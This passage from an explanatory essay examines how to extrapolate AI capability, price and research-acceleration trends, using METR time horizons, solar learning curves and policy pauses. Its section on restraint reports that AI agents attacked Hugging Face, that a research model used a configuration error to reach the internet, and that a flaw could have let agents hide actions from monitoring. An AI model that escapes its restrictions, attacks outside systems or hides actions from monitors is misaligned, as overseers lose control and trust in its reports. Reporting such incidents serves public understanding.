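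Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, because unreliability is the main problem with current AI. A model's time horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5 gave it a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first horizon is nearly 11 times the second, a difference of 3.4 doublings, the same as between 16 hours and a month of work.

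METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, requiring more reliability delays the date when models reach a given horizon without changing the trend, though the delay can be long. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 95% success gives a horizon of about two minutes, which is 7.3 doublings below the 50% figure, or 21 months at the 89-day rate. That extrapolation goes well beyond what the tasks can support. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. Marcus is right that nobody has shown how the trend behaves at 95% or 99%.

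Users need less overall reliability when they can predict the failures. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that learns which tasks the model reliably completes can use it for those with far more confidence than a 50% success rate suggests.

Personal errands seem to be less predictable. In ShellBench, a test built from anonymised records of people using AI agents, each model attempted every task three times. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. About 10% of the attempts that got a correct result still broke a safety requirement.

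Smooth improvements in reliability can also produce an abrupt change in usefulness. If a project has ten steps and nobody checks the work between them, a system with an 80% chance of success at each step will complete the whole project 11% of the time. At 95% per step, the completion rate is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. An employer might see almost no benefit for years and then a great deal within one or two model releases. Checking the work between steps would make the benefit start earlier and grow more gradually.

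### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that mostly make them easier. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of the differences: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks involve scarce resources or heavy penalties for mistakes. He also says the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

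METR accepts much of this. It says its human testers lack the background knowledge of people who do the same work every day, so their times are closer to a new employee's than an expert's. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. But it found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If the growth rate carries over to real work and only the level is wrong, the chart can still help predict dates, and Witkin's conclusion is too strong.

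The first detailed records of real work come from AI companies. From these records, Naam estimates that models completed 80% of tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Researchers had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because experts work faster on familiar problems.

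A gap of 33 to 41 times is a little over five doublings. If the gap stays constant, real work lags behind the chart by 15 months at the fastest doubling time and nearly three years at the slowest. But Naam argues the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

The trend in OpenAI's results depends on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the middle of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are very little data for fitting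 a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside both. Still, the calculation suggests that agents improved quickly on long tasks but kept failing many short ones, so METR's assumption that both horizons grow together may not hold for real work.

Success rates in the records are harder to compare over time than benchmark scores because the tasks change. OpenAI warns that researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved. If researchers assigned harder tasks, the success rates understate the improvement. If they learned which tasks to avoid assigning, the rates overstate it.

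Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which averages don't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Tasks that require judgement appear to be harder still. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised by the results, according to Newsroom America.

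Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can therefore score high on the index and still fall short in an ordinary office job, even at the organisation that publishes the index.

Answers from OpenAI's researchers suggest that a tool can be very valuable even if it fails at more than half of the longer tasks. The company asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These were hypothetical choices by people whose employer sells the agents. Most of the researchers still credited people with the main ideas behind recent models. A forecaster should therefore use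 a much lower threshold for predicting when AI will help with research than for predicting when it will replace researchers.

### Using a trend when the threshold is unknown

All of these choices affect the date of a single milestone, "a month of work":

| Meaning of the milestone | Current horizon | Doubling time | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy software tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 89 to 196 days | March to October 2027 |
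| The same, with a tenfold higher threshold | 40 hours | 89 to 196 days | December 2027 to July 2029 |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, 80% success | 16 minutes | 89 to 196 days | January 2029 to October 2031 |
| The same, at the 80% growth estimated above | 16 minutes | about 19 months | early 2041 |

The last row shows how much depends on the growth rate, but seven months of data from two bands of tasks is too little to support using that row as a forecast. The trend is more useful for the other rows, because anyone who predicts a departure from it has to explain why the pace would change. Either kind of departure could happen, but someone who expects month-long tidy tasks before the end of 2026 must expect progress to speed up well beyond the fastest measured rate, and someone who expects them only after 2030 must expect a marked slowdown.

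People can also run the calculation backwards, from a forecast date to the threshold it implies. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI, which it defined as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median forecast was 2050. Even with a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon in 2050 would be hundreds of billions of working years, more than any sensible threshold requires. The experts must therefore expect the trend to slow greatly, or think software tasks are a poor guide to other occupations. Researchers could learn which they believe by surveying them, but not from METR's data.

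The institute's definition also requires the AI to cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. This part of the threshold is a price, like the threshold for solar, and forecasters can extrapolate the AI's cost once a model can do the work.

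## Policy and self-acceleration as forces on the trend

Price trends reflect government policy and investment as well as engineering progress. Solar panels were subsidized as they got cheaper, so anyone who extended their price trend was also assuming that support would continue at roughly its past pace. Extending AI trends requires similar assumptions about spending and law. It also requires an assumption that solar forecasters never had to make, that the technology itself won't change how fast researchers improve it.

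### How solar subsidies made later subsidies cheaper

For decades solar electricity cost too much to compete with ordinary power stations, so some governments made up the difference. Germany, for example, passed a law in 2000 that made solar panels worth buying by guaranteeing their owners a fixed price for the electricity for 20 years. As developers installed more panels, manufacturers built bigger factories and improved their methods, and later panels needed smaller subsidies.

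Suppose solar electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour, the market price is $60, and the government covers the $40 gap. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost falls by a fifth each time cumulative production doubles. The first doubling lowers the cost to $80, which halves the subsidy to $20. The second lowers the cost to $64 and the subsidy to $4. After the third, the cost is below the market price and no subsidy is needed.

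The total bill falls too, although each doubling adds twice as much solar power as the one before. If the government sets the subsidy rate at the start of each doubling and keeps it there until the next, the second doubling costs the same as the first, and the third costs less than half as much. Cheaper policy is also easier to defend politically, which makes further support more likely.

Demand can eventually keep prices falling without government support. As Our World in Data describes it, lower prices make a technology worth using in new places, and the extra demand lowers prices again. But if a government withdraws its support before solar can compete, the process may stop, and a trend fitted to the subsidised years won't predict that.

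### What wartime production shows about demand

How much a subsidy lowers a technology's cost depends on whether producing more of it makes it cheaper. Ordinary price records can't show whether it does, because lower prices also raise production, and because the effect of steadily growing production can't be separated from improvements that would have come with time anyway.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to avoid both problems. Battlefield needs, more than price, determined how many weapons the government ordered. Production also rose steeply, levelled off and then shrank, so it did not simply rise with time. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept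 falling.

They estimated an equation of this form:

log(cost) = constant + α × time + β × log(cumulative production)

Here β captures the effect of experience with the product, and α captures improvement that would have happened anyway, such as knowledge arriving from other industries. The 2020 working paper by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer gives results for three sets of data. The learning rates below follow from its estimates of β:

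| Data | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven categories | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore mattered about equally. Our World in Data cites the study but credits the fall in prices to cumulative experience, leaving out the effect of time.

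The contract-price result is the weakest. When the researchers let each category have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. They also had no monthly data on research spending for each product. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while solar manufacturers and AI developers keep changing their designs.

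With the same split, a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year would still get about 5% cheaper each year if experience stopped growing. After ten years, its cost would be 59% of the starting level instead of 35%. Removing a subsidy would then slow the trend substantially without ending it. But the effect of experience varied widely between products, so one half is a poor guess for any particular product.

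### Regulation and nuclear costs

Policy can also raise costs, and people often cite nuclear power as the example. Stricter safety rules can require more material and more inspections, or force builders to redo finished work. Delays add interest on money already borrowed. On this account, American nuclear costs rose largely because of political choices.

Researchers disagree about how much regulation contributed to the rise in American reactor costs. The reactors were designed site by site, which would have slowed learning under any rules. The two causes are hard to separate because a new rule often requires a new design.

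Why costs rose matters for extending the trend, because looser rules could reverse the increase if regulation caused most of it, but would help much less if complexity and poor project management did. The cost series alone can't show which explanation is right.

### When progress provokes restraint

Falling solar prices made governments more willing to support solar. In AI, progress can have the opposite effect, because a more capable model may frighten its own developer or a government into slowing down. The main forms of restraint act on different things:

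| Restraint | What it affects first | Likely effect on published trends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | capability | stronger models arrive later |
| Shelved release | public access | public results lag behind the company's own |
| Limits on data-centre power and permits | price of computation | prices fall more slowly, then training slows |
| Chip export controls | capability in the restricted countries | national trends move apart |
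| EU powers over general-purpose models | public access in Europe | little change unless developers alter their models everywhere |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the clearest case so far. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and by August the company had early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

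In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. AI's ability to find ways out of restricted systems caused the pause but also helped to end it, because OpenAI used teams of AI agents to search its own systems for such flaws and then fixed the ones they found.

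The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If every developer worldwide had stopped for that long, a time horizon that doubles every 89 days would have ended up 18% lower. The real effect on the frontier was probably smaller, because only one company stopped and some of its work continued.

The safeguards may matter for longer than the pauses. Help Net Security reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation it covers. If a company had to monitor all its customers' requests this way and passed on the full cost, prices would rise once, by 20%. If prices otherwise kept falling at Zhu's rate of 40% a year, they would return to their earlier level in about four months.

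Further pauses are plausible. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research announced new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. About 1,337 employees of AI companies have also asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

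OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra differs from a pause in training because a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell. A forecaster who follows only public models would see progress slow, while the company's own researchers might still be getting faster. If a company releases a model it has held back for months, the same forecaster could see a sudden jump in capabilities that the company already had.

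Limits on data centres act more slowly. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. A halt to grid approvals, like the one in Texas, leaves existing data centres running, so it first makes computation scarcer and more expensive than it would have been. It affects training later, when developers can't find enough power for a larger run.

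American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. The controls hold back AI capability more directly in China than elsewhere, and they could make chips slightly cheaper for everyone else by removing some buyers. They also give Chinese developers a strong reason to find methods that need less computation, and other developers can copy those methods if the Chinese companies publish them.

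The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, fine their developers and, in serious cases, order a model withdrawn from the European market. Such an order would cut off European customers without making the model less capable. It would affect the worldwide trend only if developers changed how they train models to keep selling in Europe.

### When a trend becomes a target

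Governments and investors can also speed up a trend, sometimes because they have seen it. Chip makers did this for decades with Moore's law. They published joint roadmaps to show suppliers how much better the next generation of equipment had to be, which helped bring about the progress the law predicted.

Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used in training, play a similar part in AI, because investors who expect the trend to continue fund the computation needed to extend it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that AI companies extrapolated these laws and invested heavily in chips as a result. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

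This makes a trend steadier while funding continues and more fragile if investors lose confidence. A stock of computing power that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, spending on new chips has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to sustain that growth, or roughly 40-fold in four years. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI research will "run out of GDP", a limit that a forecaster could not detect from the past growth rate.

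Revenue can pay for part of the growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic's share grows. The acceleration is therefore not clear evidence that a feedback loop is getting stronger.

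Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold every year while the other grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, though neither company has sped up. The combined growth rate cannot exceed 10-fold unless the faster company accelerates.

Targets can also distort AI benchmarks, which are much easier to game than measurements of solar power in watts. Once investors and customers watch a benchmark, developers have a reason to train for it, and scores may stay on trend after the underlying ability has fallen behind.

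### AI that speeds up AI research

Sales of cheap solar panels gave manufacturers money for research, but the panels could not help design better ones. AI models can help develop their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. Chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but AI could take over far more of the work.

AI companies publish several measures of how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more Anthropic figures. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a test of decisions about AI research, the Mythos preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

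OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much the company uses AI. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep climb from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

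None of these numbers measures how much faster AI research is going. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and spending $600 a day shows only that researchers find the tools worth using or that their employer encourages it. Estimates of productivity are lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain. Both groups were estimating their own output, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

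### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people, chips and other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The condition is:

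return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1, and effort has had to double each time efficiency doubled to keep the pace steady. Capability rises by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

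For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, a gain of about 15% per ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, by spreading the fourfold productivity increase reported at Anthropic over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be growing stronger.

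At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by 48%, about half the increase needed for the loop to sustain itself. Even below that threshold, the loop speeds up progress. If the numbers in the model stayed constant, steady progress would be about 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would produce. The measured trend may already include part of that gain.

This conclusion could easily change with different estimates. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the required gain drops to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would raise the required gain again. And if AI made researchers only twice as productive, the top of the range in METR's survey, the actual gain would be about 4% a point,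 which is too small in either case.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the rate there was more than 17% a point, enough to pass the original test. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What could weaken the loop

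If developers lack the chips to run experiments, smarter models will mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas. Some algorithmic improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others in which algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. A shortage of data centres would therefore slow progress both by limiting training directly and by making new algorithms less useful.

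AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst of progress a "growth spurt". On a chart, its beginning would look just like the beginning of a lasting acceleration.

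Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research agents to robots that pick the apples within easy reach. METR's test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun is consistent with this model. The Decoder reports that people had already made the program 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that the agents started from a late, highly optimised version. Most of the easy gains were gone, and the agents added little. They might have added far more if they had started from the original version.

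Naam's comparison of real work with METR's chart is another reason to expect weak feedback for now. If he is right that the 80% horizon grew slowly at OpenAI, benchmark gains lead to much smaller gains in the laboratory, and only after a delay. But when researchers can easily check the results, one good idea from an unreliable agent can make up for many failures.

The loop could also speed up AI research without much effect on the rest of the economy. Programs can check whether a training method runs faster, so developers can keep training models on that kind of work. Legal advice and management have no such automatic check. Time horizons on software tasks might then rise quickly while the date when AI could replace office workers barely changed.

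Forecasters disagree widely about how likely an acceleration is. In August 2025, the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median expert gave 20%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A system could do that without progress accelerating, so the forecasts don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest very different views of how soon AI could take over its own development.

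### Moving the forecast date

Suppose the present trend reaches some threshold in four years. A one-year pause and a doubled rate of progress, each starting now, change the wait as follows:

One-year pause: 4 + 1 = 5 years

Doubled rate: 4 / 2 = 2 years

The pause delays every threshold by a year, while the doubled rate halves the wait. The pause therefore matters more for thresholds less than two years away, and acceleration matters more for those further off. This assumes that the pause delays progress by its full length. Developers who stopped training for a year could still collect chips and work on algorithms, and might catch up afterwards.

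The same two changes can be applied to prices. If prices fall by 40% a year, they will be at 13% of today's level after four years. If they stay flat for one of those years, they will be at 22%, and if they fall twice as fast on a log scale, they will be below 2%. A pause in training wouldn't necessarily stop prices from falling, however, because existing models can get cheaper while nobody trains new ones.

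The random-walk method bases its error margin on past changes, which for AI include no year-long halt and no long period in which AI doubled the speed of its own development. It also assumes that shocks are random, with the same odds every year. But restraint and self-acceleration both become more likely as models become more capable, and either could change the average rate of progress for years. A sudden acceleration is also one of the most likely reasons for a government to order a pause.

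A wide interval can hide the problem. On the lower estimate of volatility, the 95% interval for Zhu's index in July 2030 runs from 2% to 77% of the July 2026 price. That range includes the result of a one-year pause and narrowly excludes the result of the doubled rate of decline. But more years of calm data would narrow the interval without reducing either risk.

Forecasters can't solve this by waiting for an acceleration to show up in the data, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI research with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. In the paper's model, AI research can cross that threshold before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast without crossing it. The two cases can look the same on a capability chart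 for some time, so forecasters need direct measurements of this feedback, such as how much research a new model adds.

Until companies publish those measurements, a forecaster can add the two risks using their own estimates. For illustration, if a threshold four years away on the trend has a 15% chance of a one-year delay and a 20% chance of arriving in half the time, the average wait is 3.75 years, close to the trend's four. But the possible dates now range from two to five years away, and someone planning for the threshold needs to be ready for it in two.
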